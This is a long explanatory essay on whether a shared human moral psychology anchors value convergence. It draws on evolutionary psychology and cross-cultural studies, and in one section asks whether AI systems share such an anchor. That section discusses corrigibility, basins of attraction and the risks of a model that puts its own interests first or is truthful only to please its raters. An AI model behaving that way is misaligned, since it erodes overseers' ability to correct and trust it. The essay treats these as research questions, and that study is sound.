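# Does shared human nature keep human values close together, and do AI systems share it?

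## What does it mean to say that a shared human nature anchors moral change?

People and societies change their minds about right and wrong, and the changes often seem to run in similar directions. One possible explanation is that all humans have roughly the same moral psychology, the mental capacities behind moral judgments and feelings, so people who start from different moral views may still correct them in similar ways. This idea now has practical importance in research on artificial intelligence (AI), because developers are unlikely to give a powerful AI system exactly the right values on the first attempt. It therefore matters whether such a system would notice and correct small errors in its values, as people sometimes do.

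In 1971 residents of Durham, North Carolina, met for ten days to discuss how to carry out the court-ordered desegregation of the city's schools. C. P. Ellis, who led the local Ku Klux Klan, and Ann Atwater, a Black civil rights activist, chaired the meetings together. According to the online encyclopedia NCpedia, they greatly disliked each other. In an interview with Studs Terkel, reprinted in the North Coast Times Eagle (2004), Ellis later described a turning point. Atwater told him that her daughter came home crying every day because a teacher made fun of Atwater in front of the other children. Ellis's son had come home crying too, after a teacher mocked his Klansman father. From then on, Ellis said, they worked well together. Atwater, in *Reflections by Ann G. Atwater*, recalled that both camps had made so much noise that they could not hear the children who were suffering.

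Pity for a humiliated child did not immediately change Ellis's politics. He still disliked integration and went along with it because it was the law. At the end of the ten days, he finally held up his Klan card and offered to tear it up if that would improve the schools. *Why I Quit the Klan* (Terkel and Ellis, 1980) also traces the change partly to common interests, since poor families of both races needed better schools and higher wages. Guilt, another moral feeling, worked against the change when old friends telephoned to accuse him of selling out the white race.

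Ellis's break with the Klan was a moral correction, a change in which a person or society gives up a moral view or practice it comes to regard as wrong. That judgement may be mistaken, so a man who talked himself into joining the Klan could also have made a moral correction in this sense. Convergence is the movement of different people's values towards one another, whether or not the values they end up sharing are right.

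Moral emotions, such as sympathy, guilt, shame, gratitude and indignation, are feelings that respond to how people treat one another. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Moral Emotions* (2003) that an emotion is more moral the more easily it arises in people with no stake in what happened, and the more it prompts action that helps others or upholds the social order. As a simpler test, he suggested imagining a perfectly selfish creature that cooperates only when it expects to profit. The moral emotions are those that humans feel and this creature does not. Haidt holds that evolution gave all humans the same broad families of moral emotion, while each culture shapes the particular emotions within them.

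### Two senses of "anchor"

In this debate, an anchor is a shared feature of minds that limits how far their values drift apart or pulls those values towards a common region. Writers often conflate these two claims.

A limit rules out some moralities without favoring any of the rest. Suppose human nature makes it impossible for any lasting society to treat indifference to its own children as a virtue. That limit would still allow slavery and blood feuds, as well as their abolition. A pull makes societies more likely to move toward some moralities than others. If human nature pulls societies away from slavery, those that have it should tend to abandon it, and at a higher rate than societies without it adopt it.

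A narrow range of values across many societies at one time supports the claim that human nature limits human values. The claim that human nature also pulls on those values needs evidence of change over time, and signs that human nature caused the change.

Neither claim shows that the values people end up with are right. Philosophers use evolutionary debunking arguments to question the authority of our values on the basis of their origins. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate these arguments with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. On this argument, natural selection resembles the pill because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce,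 whether or not they were correct. If it gave everyone the same attitudes, their agreement is no further evidence that those attitudes are correct.

Dale and Saad stress that such arguments are extremely controversial. One response is constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. Shared human attitudes would then help determine what is right, but creatures that evolved differently could have different moral facts.

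If human nature pulls moral change towards what satisfies human feeling, it could also pull it towards revenge. Haidt counts the emotions behind ostracism and murderous vengeance as part of our moral nature. He and John Sabini showed people film scenes of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. Viewers were dissatisfied when the victim forgave the offender and grew from the loss. They preferred the offender to suffer, to know why, and if possible to suffer in public.

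### Basins of attraction

An anchor that pulls has what mathematicians call a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process of change leads to the same endpoint. For example, rain that falls anywhere on one side of a ridge ends in the same river, but rain that falls a metre beyond the ridge may end in another. The broader the basin, the more error a starting point can contain without changing the endpoint.

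In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) applied the idea to AI systems that accept correction. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people to find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. An ordinary goal-seeking system prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences persists or grows. A corrigible system prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but even then it knows that the overseer would want its approximation to improve. Starting points that are imperfect but close enough therefore lead to an acceptable outcome.

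Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a stumble does little harm. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still do serious harm, and that a system that has to learn corrigibility may learn it unreliably.

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, replied that this shifts the problem to the overseer. People can have distorted values themselves. They may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, reward moral certainty over doubt, or take no interest in arguments against their own beliefs, and a corrigible AI would faithfully serve those distorted values. The human and the AI together can count on reaching good values only if a broad basin also surrounds the overseer's true values, and Dai asks how anyone could find out whether it does. He adds that if it does, the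 same basin would also help AI designs that try to learn human values directly, and corrigibility would lose much of its special appeal.

Dai received widely varying answers. Abram Demski guessed that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others, because sound general principles of reasoning tend to expose their own mistakes, while particular value judgements are easier to get wrong. Another commenter would find a single endpoint astonishing, because the AI shapes society, which in turn shapes the people who correct the AI. People could approve of each step at the time, and the series could still end somewhere that people today would reject. A third attributed the pull to contact with reality, since many distorted values rest on errors that people can check.

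All this is conjecture. There is little data even on corrigibility, where the argument is older and more definite. Wilbin reports that Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, knows of essentially no empirical work on that proposal.

### The argument in steps

The case for human nature as an anchor, and its bearing on AI, comes down to four steps.

1. Humans share a moral psychology.
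2. That psychology drives moral correction.
3. Because people share it, their corrections converge.
4. An AI system whose values are slightly wrong would correct itself in the same way only if it shares whatever does this work in humans.

People who accept all four steps can still draw opposite conclusions about AI. Pessimists think AI systems lack this anchor because they have no evolved brain and no moral emotions. On this view, a small error in their values will stay or grow, so developers have to get the values almost exactly right. Optimists think AI systems either have the anchor already, because they learn from an immense record of human moral life, or could be designed to have it. In that case, it would be good enough for developers to get the values nearly right.

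Some steps are more secure than others. Step 1 is backed by a biological argument that sexual reproduction keeps complex mental machinery common to a whole species. Step 3 is a claim about causes, which some philosophers extend to idealised reflection, meaning what someone would value with full information, consistent views and unlimited time to think. The commenter who pointed to reality offers a serious rival explanation for step 3. If shared facts and institutions bring values together, an AI that lives among them might converge with us without feeling anything. Ellis's story fits either explanation, because he and Atwater had common interests as well as the shared experience of seeing their children cry.

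Step 4 depends on what "whatever does this work" covers. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a post that argues for a basin, sets three conditions. The AI must be willing to revise its own goals. It must understand that people want it to share their values, and care about that. Its revisions must make net progress without taking it out of the basin on the way. The second condition requires some kind of concern, and the post accepts that an AI without it starts outside the basin, but guilt and sympathy are not on the list. The post also treats one human inheritance as a hazard, because a system that learned to act from human examples may think of itself as a human would and put its own interests first.

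### A toy model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real population. Represent a person's view on some moral question as a point on a line. At each step the view moves a fraction k of the way towards an anchor, and accident and fashion push it in a random direction:

new value = old value + k × (anchor − old value) + noise

Suppose many people start from the same point and the noise at each step has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. With no anchor, k is 0 and the random pushes accumulate, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. After 100 steps the variance is 100, so the spread is 10 and still growing.

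When k is 0.1, each step shrinks existing deviations to 0.9 of their size, and the variance to 0.81 of its size, before the noise adds 1 to the variance. The variance V stops changing when V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and a spread of about 2.3. Starting points also matter less over time. If someone begins 20 units from the anchor, their average position is about 7 units from it after ten steps and 0.1 after fifty.

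That anchor pulls values towards the centre. An anchor that only limits values can be modelled by replacing the pull with walls at −4 and +4 that bounce values back. People then scatter evenly between the walls, and the spread is again about 2.3, so a survey on a single day would find the same amount of disagreement in both populations. Tracking views over time would distinguish them, because a view at 2 returns towards the centre by 0.2 per step under the pull and by less than 0.02 between the walls.

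A second mind follows the same rule with the same k, but its anchor is at 10, while the human anchor is at 0. It starts at 0, in full agreement with the human average. After seven steps it has moved on average more than halfway to 10, and it then settles around 10 with a spread of 2.3. It recovers from disturbances exactly as well as the human mind does. Its initial agreement with people keeps it near the human average for only a few steps and has no lasting effect.

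Christiano's corrigible system corresponds to a different arrangement, in which the AI's anchor is the overseer's current view. If the overseer has no anchor and both are subject to noise, the gap between them settles near 3.2, but they drift together without limit, which is a simple version of what Dai worries about.

In one respect, the model makes anchors look more reliable than they may be. Its pull toward the anchor grows with distance, so it draws people back no matter where they start. Real minds may have more than one stable set of values, and where a person starts could determine which set they are drawn toward. If Ellis had acted on the guilt his Klan friends stirred up, his moral emotions would have carried him back to the views he started with.

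### Where an AI system's anchor could come from

The AI systems in this debate are mostly language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adapt to act as assistants or agents. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of mostly human text; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape the model's conduct with examples, ratings or rewards. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whatever produced it. A model that tells the truth out of something like concern for the user gets the same reward as one that does so to please its raters.

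Language models show a simple kind of pull that researchers can measure. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They passed each result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 50 rounds. Then they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text, such as its toxicity or length, from the same property of the first. From these lines, they estimated the position towards which the texts move and the strength of that pull, between 0 and 1. In the toy model with k at 0.1, the slope of such a line after 50 steps would be about 0.005, so the final value would hardly depend on the starting value.

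Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than tight ones, and the attractor for toxicity was stronger than the one for length. The experiment used models from 2024 and earlier and tracked features of texts while the models stayed fixed, so it did not test whether a model's values would correct themselves. Perez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, can change an attractor's strength and position, which is relevant to the optimists' hope that an anchor could come from design.

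## Why would one species share a single moral psychology?

The way sexual reproduction shuffles genes gives a biological reason to expect that humans share a moral psychology, separate from any evidence gained by comparing societies. Writers in this debate call this the psychological unity of humankind, the claim that all humans have the same complex mental mechanisms, though these vary in strength.

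### The argument from sexual reproduction

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) try to explain how people can share a common nature when everyone except an identical twin has a unique set of genes. They point out that human stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity, but nearly everyone has one, with the same tissues and connections to other organs. They expect minds to vary in the same limited way.

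Tooby and Cosmides first argue that the mind's work is hard, even when it can feel easy, as in seeing an object or judging whether to trust someone. Researchers in artificial intelligence had found that even a program that moves half a dozen blocks around a small area needs elaborate built-in procedures. Machinery that complex needs many genes. Even bacteria depend on sets of more than 50 genes working together, and Tooby and Cosmides estimate that the human female reproductive system depends on thousands.

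Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. Each egg or sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes, so a combination rarely reaches a child intact. A gene will reliably occur with the others it needs only if nearly everyone carries those others.

As a simplified calculation, suppose a mental mechanism needs ten particular gene variants, each inherited independently. If each variant has a frequency of 0.5, the chance that an egg or sperm carries all ten is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If each has a frequency of 0.99, the chance is about 90%. A mechanism that needs more variants requires each one to be even closer to universal. With 100 variants at 0.99, only about 37% of eggs and sperm carry the full set.

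Someone who happens to inherit a complete set of variants from one parent usually won't pass it on. If each of the ten variants has a frequency of 0.5, and a man inherits all ten from his mother and an average set from his father, each variant has a three in four chance of getting into a given sperm. A sperm will therefore carry all ten about 6% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, selection cannot easily build a mechanism whose parts are all rare. Suppose a complete ten-gene mechanism gives its owner 10% more surviving offspring, an incomplete one gives nothing, and, for simplicity, each person has one copy of each gene. Each variant then helps only people who have the other nine. If those nine each have a frequency of 0.5, one person in 512 has them all, and the variant's average advantage is about 0.02%. If they each have a frequency of 0.99, the advantage is about 9%. Complex mechanisms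 therefore have to evolve in small steps, with each new gene improving something that most of the population already has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, restated the argument for a general audience in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He imagines a mechanism with six interdependent parts, each of which needs a gene that 10% of the population carries. Only one person in a million would have all six genes. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species must be universal. He adds that later genes lock earlier ones in place, because once genes B, C and D depend on gene A, a mutation that would improve A on its own may break the other three.

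Yudkowsky also claims that gene A must be nearly universal before selection does much for gene B. A commenter on the post objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B doesn't harm people without A. B then keeps a fifth of its advantage, which may be enough. The objection is right about two genes, but both still move towards universality, because A becomes more useful as B spreads. The objection fails for ten genes that depend on one another and each stand at 20%, because each keeps only about one two-millionth of its advantage.

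Tooby and Cosmides argue that the complex differences between men and women don't require separate sets of genes, because both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs. A man carries genes for building a uterus, but a single gene on the Y chromosome switches his development to male. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines sex. A similar switch could in principle produce two kinds of moral mind within one species, but each person would still carry the instructions for both.

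Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the remaining genetic variety to disease. A parasite that has adapted to a parent's proteins has to adapt again to a child whose proteins differ. They compare this with three houses built to the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but all three have the same rooms. Differences in proteins still disturb the brain slightly as a side effect, so people vary in their tastes, talents and how easily they get angry.

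The argument shows that if guilt depends on a complex mechanism that needs many genes, then nearly everyone has those genes. It does not establish that guilt depends on such a mechanism. Children might instead learn guilt from the people around them, using more general abilities to feel and to learn. Defenders of an evolved moral psychology therefore also have to explain why selection would have favoured moral emotions.

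### How selection could produce moral emotions

Helping others at one's own expense looks like a habit that selection would remove. Stevens and Duque (2016) summarise two classic answers. The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a costly act can pay, in evolutionary terms, when it helps individuals who share some of the helper's genes. His rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

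r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. Suppose the helper loses one child and the recipient raises three more. For a full sister, r is 1/2, so r × b is 1.5, which is greater than c, and the gene for helping spreads. For a first cousin, r is 1/8, so r × b is only 0.375, and the gene would spread only if the cousin gained more than eight children.

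Nobody has to do this calculation, because selection can act on a feeling, such as affection for the children one grows up with, that produces roughly the right behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, trace both love for family members and the avoidance of incest to evolved mechanisms for recognising kin.

Unrelated people also help each other. Robert Trivers explained this in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) by the chance that the favour will be returned. If the giver of a favour loses 1 unit of benefit and the receiver gains 3, and the receiver later returns a favour of the same size with probability q, the giver gains 3q − 1 on average, which is positive when q is above one third. The danger is that the receiver cheats by taking the favour and giving nothing back.

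On Trivers's account, several emotions help people manage this danger. Sympathy leads them to help those in great need, for whom a favour that takes little effort does the most good. Gratitude prompts them to repay favours, and to repay more when the helper gave up more. Moralistic anger makes a helper stop giving to a cheat and threaten punishment. Guilt leads someone who has cheated to make amends before the partner stops cooperating. Trivers also counts some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy as adaptations, since a convincing show of guilt can benefit a cheat as much as real guilt. If he is right, the moral psychology that people share includes adaptations for cheating.

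Reciprocity alone does not prove that an animal has these feelings. Stevens and Duque describe an experiment in which Krams and colleagues gave pairs of flycatchers a choice between two neighbouring pairs, each with an owl close by. One neighbouring pair had earlier helped them against an owl, and the other had refused. Thirty of the 32 pairs attacked the owl near the neighbours who had helped, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the other neighbours. Flycatchers probably do not feel guilt in the human sense, so the fact that people repay favours is weak evidence about what motivates them to do it.

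Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain fairness differently in *A mutualistic approach to morality*. They argue that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners in joint work. If two equally able hunters bring home 10 kilograms of meat together, and either could easily find another partner, a hunter who offers 3 kilograms and keeps 7 will soon lose his partner to someone who offers 5. A hunter who accepts 3 when others get 5 will be worse fed than his rivals. Both pressures favour an equal split. A hunter who contributes more will get better offers from other partners, so his share will rise. This fits the economic games that Baumard and colleagues review, in which effort, talent and prior claims all influence how people divide money.

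Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, supports the general approach but argues that it omits how human fairness characteristically overrides merit to help people in need. The omission matters for moral correction. A sense of fairness that depended only on what people could bring to a bargain would give little protection to an enslaved person, who cannot leave a bad partner, or to someone too ill to work, who has little to offer a new one.

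But Baumard and colleagues distinguish why humans have morality from how moral judgement works. A feeling can evolve for one reason and be about something else. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception still feel it. Likewise, sympathy may have evolved because it helped relatives and won allies, but people can feel it for any crying child.

### How one mind registers another's distress

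These theories explain why caring about others could be advantageous, but not how one person senses what another is feeling. Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed an answer, the perception-action model, in *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002). In their model, attending to another individual's state, such as fear or pain, automatically activates the same representations in the observer's brain as being in that state does. These representations then prepare the matching bodily responses, such as a wince or a faster heartbeat, unless something inhibits them. The observer therefore registers another's distress partly by experiencing a faint version of it.

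If that is right, having similar brains gives people similar feelings and also lets them use their own reactions as a guide to everyone else's. Some writers doubt that an AI system with a very different makeup could use itself as a guide to people in this way. Preston and de Waal's model also predicts that empathy will be stronger towards individuals who are familiar or similar to the observer, and for kinds of distress that the observer has experienced. Ellis and Atwater were an unusually close match because their children had suffered the same treatment at school.

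Empathy in this sense does not guarantee kindness. A torturer can use an accurate sense of what hurts, and a person overwhelmed by someone else's pain may leave the room. The model explains how one person's suffering can affect another, but whether the observer helps depends on other motives, including the ones that Hamilton and Trivers tried to explain.

### Where people can still differ

Tooby and Cosmides accept that some people feel things more strongly than others. They imagine a mechanism for aggression that everyone has but that switches on more easily in some people because of inherited differences, giving them a "shorter fuse". In another of their examples, two people can have the same experiences with only one developing a phobia of snakes, because their thresholds differ. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that the other person lacks the fear mechanism altogether.

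A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that although everyone may be able to feel pity, how much they feel varies enormously between people and situations, and psychopaths may feel none. The commenter concluded that psychological unity implies only that a given person will feel some unknown amount of pity, perhaps none, which is uninformative.

A shared emotional mechanism determines what triggers a feeling and what the feeling tends to make people do. If pity generally rises with visible suffering and prompts people to help, a speaker who wants strangers to feel more pity can show them suffering. A mind without this mechanism would have no pity for the speaker to appeal to.

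Still, the objection weakens the inference from a shared psychology to a shared anchor. In the previous section's toy model, someone whose pull k is 0.1 closes half of any gap to the anchor in about seven steps. Someone with the same anchor and a k of 0.01 takes 69 steps, and the spread around the anchor is about 7 instead of 2.3. Both have the mechanism, but over a human lifetime the second might look like someone without an anchor.

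Identical feelings can also set people against each other. Suppose two fathers love their children in exactly the same way, but there is only enough food for one family. Their aims conflict because each man loves his own children. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that if everyone wants to promote their own ends, the desires of all humans may have little in common. An anchor therefore has to come from feelings that extend beyond oneself and one's allies. Kin selection and reciprocity give the least reason to expect such feelings towards strangers who can offer nothing in return.

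Circumstances also make people's values differ. Trivers held that everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies, and that development sets the balance between them to suit local conditions. Tooby and Cosmides likewise suggest that violent treatment in childhood may prepare a person, possibly for life, to live in a violent society. Suppose people everywhere follow an unconscious rule to be aggressive where others prey on the passive, and peaceful where others punish aggression. People raised in one society may then admire revenge, while people raised in another admire restraint, although both have the same moral psychology. If moral emotions work this way, it takes both shared psychology and shared circumstances to make values converge.

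A psychological rule that everyone shares can even produce differences that run in families. If everyone is aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed, strong people will be aggressive more often than weak people. Strength is partly inherited, so aggressiveness will look partly inherited too, although the mechanism behind it is the same in everyone. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability. Finding that moral temperament is heritable therefore doesn't show that people have different moral mechanisms.

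### Variety that selection maintains or creates

Selection usually removes variety, but it preserves variety when a trait is more advantageous the rarer it is. Biologists illustrate this with "hawks", which fight over a resource, and "doves", which give way to hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the resource is worth 20 points and the loser of a fight between two hawks is injured, which subtracts 60 points. A hawk then averages −20 against another hawk and gets 20 against a dove. A dove gets nothing against a hawk and 10 against another dove. When hawks are rare, they do well because they nearly always meet doves. Once hawks make up a third of the population, both types average about 6.7, and any further increase in hawks puts them at a disadvantage.

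Cheats might persist among cooperative people in the same way, as a permanent minority with little guilt. Their personality could not depend on a large set of genes that only cheats carry, because recombination would break up the set each generation. But a single genetic switch or a cue in childhood could produce it, or many people might each cheat some of the time. Tooby and Cosmides asked for evidence that the traits of a proposed type fit together, that the combination makes adaptive sense, and that its advantage shrinks as it becomes more common. In 1990 they knew of no human personality trait that had passed all these tests. They did not rule out the possibility, and they cited Hamilton's suggestion that the variety of roles in human social life may favour genetic variety in psychological traits.

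*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses recent evolution in response to the belief in psychological unity. It summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a contested book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They concede that complex new adaptations probably haven't had time to evolve in the roughly 50,000 years since humans began to leave their ancestral environment, but argue that minor changes can spread much faster and still have powerful effects.

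Genetics supports them on how quickly evolution can work. If a gene gives its carriers 3% more offspring, a simple model takes it from 1% of the population to 99% in about 300 generations, or roughly 7,500 years. The post reports that the gene for digesting milk in adulthood was absent from skeletons in central and northern Europe 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and that about 80% of people there now carry it. Behaviour can change quickly too. In forty years, a Russian breeder turned wild foxes into animals that enjoy human company.

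However, a breeder can select far more harshly than nature usually does, and tameness may need little more than a change in how easily an animal becomes afraid or aggressive. The book's claims about human temperament are also much less secure than the case of milk. According to the post, many genes that have spread recently affect the nervous system, but nobody yet fully knew what they did. A gene's recent spread doesn't show that it changed how compassionate people are.

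Evolution can disable a mechanism more easily than it can build one. The post mentions fish that lose their sight within a few thousand years in dark caves, where eyes are a useless burden. One broken gene can disable a mechanism that took hundreds of genes to build. If some way of life had made guilt a disadvantage for long enough, selection could have weakened guilt among the people who lived that way, but it could not have produced a complex new moral emotion in the same time. The realistic genetic threat to a common moral psychology is therefore that shared emotions have become weaker or stronger in some people.

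### Which notion of human nature an anchor needs

Some philosophers doubt that biology is compatible with any notion of human nature. David Buller denies that evolved mental modules (special-purpose mechanisms) make up a universal human nature. Edouard Machery and Clark Barrett replied in *Debunking Adapting Minds* (2006) that his critique of evolutionary psychology fails. Machery's *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008) defends a notion of human nature that does not require universal traits.

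Machery rejects the traditional idea that human nature is a set of properties that all humans must have and that together make them human. He accepts the philosopher David Hull's argument that members of a species vary too much for this, and that any trait found in all humans and in no other animal would be a temporary accident. Machery instead defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. He compares a description of it to a field guide to birds, which describes what a robin typically looks like, even though a robin that has lost its red feathers is still a robin.

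Human nature in this sense can change over time, and other animals can share parts of it. It also sets no standard, so lacking a typical trait is not a defect. Machery includes shame, which probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes. He excludes the belief that water is wet, though it is just as common, because people learn it from experience. He also excludes traits that come in two common forms, such as the possibly separate mating psychologies of men and women. Tooby and Cosmides would count the machinery behind both forms as part of universal human nature, since nearly everyone carries the genes for it.

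Machery's notion is strong enough to support claims about whole societies. If 95 people in 100 feel pity for a beaten child, pity will probably influence the customs that all 100 live under, unless the other five are in charge. But the notion is too weak to support claims about a particular person, since we can't infer from what is typical of humans that a given dictator will come to regret his cruelty. Tooby and Cosmides' stronger claim makes it likely that he has the psychological mechanisms for regret, but leaves open how much it would take to trigger them.

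A third commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that any notion of human nature could help with moral correction. If a moral view were contrary to human nature, the commenter argued, no human could hold it, so nobody could criticise the view on that ground. This objection holds if human nature only limits what people can value, but not if it pulls them toward certain values, because people can hold a view for years while their own feelings work against it, as Ellis did in the Klan.

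Shared human nature keeps values close only if the shared feelings draw people together. One of Machery's examples of a trait that may belong to human nature is bias against outsiders, which could be as typical of humans as sympathy and as old. This bias drives apart two groups that share it, even though it is part of their shared moral psychology. To keep values close, sympathy or fairness must be typical of humans and also strong enough, often enough, to overcome such loyalties. The recombination argument supports the claim that they are typical, provided that they rest on complex evolved machinery, but it gives no reason to think that they usually overcome those loyalties.

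## How alike are moral emotions and fairness judgements across societies?

If nearly all humans have the same moral psychology, people in societies that have had little contact with one another should still praise, condemn and feel ashamed of many of the same things. Researchers have tested this prediction with anthropologists' records, invented stories and games played for money. They have found that people largely agree on which considerations matter in moral judgement, but differ much more in how heavily they weigh each one and whom they think it protects.

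### Seven kinds of cooperation

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' descriptions of the peoples they lived with. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) began with the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from biology and game theory: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. The theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven as good.

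They tested it on 60 societies from an archive of anthropological writing, a sample designed to represent every region of the world. Two of the authors read 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, from 603 sources published over 300 years. They noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. After discussing their disagreements, the three readers had 962 moral judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

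The nearly perfect score is a share of judgements, and those judgements cover some kinds of behaviour in far fewer societies than others. The readers found respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, but praise for fair division in only nine. As a rough calculation, if those nine were a random sample, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them condemned fair division even if 28% of all societies did. For property, with 54 societies, the same calculation makes it unlikely that more than about 5% are exceptions.

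Fairness is scarce in the records partly because Curry and colleagues defined it strictly. They counted the division of a resource only when it settled or prevented a dispute. The third reader had at first also counted ordinary sharing, which the records often praise. The readers' initial agreement on fairness was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 for property.

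Other features of the method may exaggerate agreement. The phrase "family loyalty" on its own counted as moral approval, but words like "loyalty" and "theft" already carry a judgement, which may be the ethnographer's rather than the society's. The readers also recorded only whether a value was present, so they could not compare its strength across societies. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Societies differed on whether family or the wider group came first. Some imposed an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others put the group's peace above it.

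In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer program to count words associated with each value, such as "clan" and "cousinly" for family. They used the counts to estimate whether a human reader would have found the value in a paragraph. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 societies | Word counts, all 256 societies |
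|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (word counts also include generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The program was a poor substitute for human readers. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 paragraphs as praising family values, including only 110 of the 138 that human readers had found. Agreement with the human readers ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family, on the same scale as before. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overestimates about equally in all societies, and that the values are therefore about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60. The similar word counts in the two groups make this plausible, but they are weaker evidence than reading the paragraphs.

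Spot checks also turned up apparent exceptions. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Other writers report that the Bedouin, Greek herders and the Pashtun admire daring thieves. Accounts of the same people can also conflict, as when one ethnographer wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and another that they have no idea of a moral obligation to return a favour. Alfano and colleagues interpret most such cases as one cooperative value overriding another, as when courage outweighs respect for property. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a society that admires theft admires bravery more.

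In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the theory doesn't explain which emotions or reasoning lead people to their moral judgements. He also pointed out that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and suggested that the wrongness of hitting someone might be more basic than any of the seven values. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge a blow by its context, and approve of it when it is punishment or self-defence.

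Bloom's first objection matters most for the idea that shared moral emotions keep human values close together. Every society has to raise children, hold groups together and settle quarrels over possessions, so different peoples could have invented similar rules without having the same emotions. Curry and colleagues allow for this, since they describe morality as a mixture of instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions.

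The list of shared values also includes some that set people against each other. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative, favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as cooperative behaviour. In older surveys they cite, people considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38 of those.

### Shame and other people's contempt

Shame provides a more direct test of whether people share moral emotions. In *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) studied it in 15 small-scale societies. They described discreditable acts and situations, and asked some participants how ashamed they would feel. Others rated how badly they would think of someone else in the same position. The two sets of ratings matched very closely.

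Sznycer and colleagues conclude that shame evolved by natural selection to warn people how much an action would lower others' opinion of them. They reject cultural contact and separate cultural evolution as explanations because the communities were so remote from one another. Remoteness is a good reason to doubt that the societies copied one another, but a weaker reason to think that the match between shame and others' disapproval is innate, because children anywhere could learn from experience what their neighbours despise. The capacity to feel bad about being despised is more likely to be innate.

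Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, identified a weakness in this kind of evidence. The events in earlier studies ranged from missing a target in a throwing game to being caught cheating on one's spouse, and when events differ that much, even crude judgements will match.

A simplified calculation shows how much the correlation between two groups' ratings depends on how widely the events range in disgracefulness. Suppose each group's ratings equal the true disgracefulness of an event plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. If true disgracefulness has a standard deviation of 3 across the events, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the events are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, although people are judging just as accurately. Leroux and colleagues therefore asked people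 in the United States and India about events that were similar in disgracefulness, and concluded that shame still tracked contempt precisely.

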